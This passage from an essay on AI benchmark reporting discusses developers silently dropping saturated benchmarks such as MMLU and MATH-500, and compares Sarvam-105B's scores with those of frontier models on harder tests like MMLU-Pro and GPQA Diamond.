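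Developers often stop reporting a benchmark without announcing it. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, surveyed four leading models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Developers had reported no MMLU or MATH-500 score for any of the four. Similarly, of the 117 models in Zhu and colleagues' data, only ten had a reported score on GSM8K and only four on HumanEval, though both had been standard tests.

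Saturation is a likely reason for leaving out a benchmark, but Agarwal and Jain caution that a developer may also want to save money or make its model look better. Readers cannot tell these motives apart. A public announcement with reasons, such as OpenAI's, lets others check the evidence and decide whether the same problems affect their own comparisons.

Models from different developers are also harder to compare when some developers stop reporting a benchmark. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, but there are no current scores for the leading models on either test. Harder tests that both sides report show a clear gap. On MMLU-Pro, Sarvam-105B scored 81.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's questions, Sarvam-105B scored 78.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 94.1%. Someone who saw only the MMLU and MATH-500 scores could easily overestimate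 how close the models are.

Leading developers' omission of MRPC and SST-2 is even less likely to change how researchers use them. The researchers who still report small gains on them in 2026 papers are comparing fine-tuning methods, and they choose their datasets based on earlier fine-tuning papers, not the reports of frontier models. These comparisons also continued after SuperGLUE was released in 2019. A notice would be more likely to reach these researchers where they download the data, such as on the GLUE website and the datasets' Hugging Face pages.
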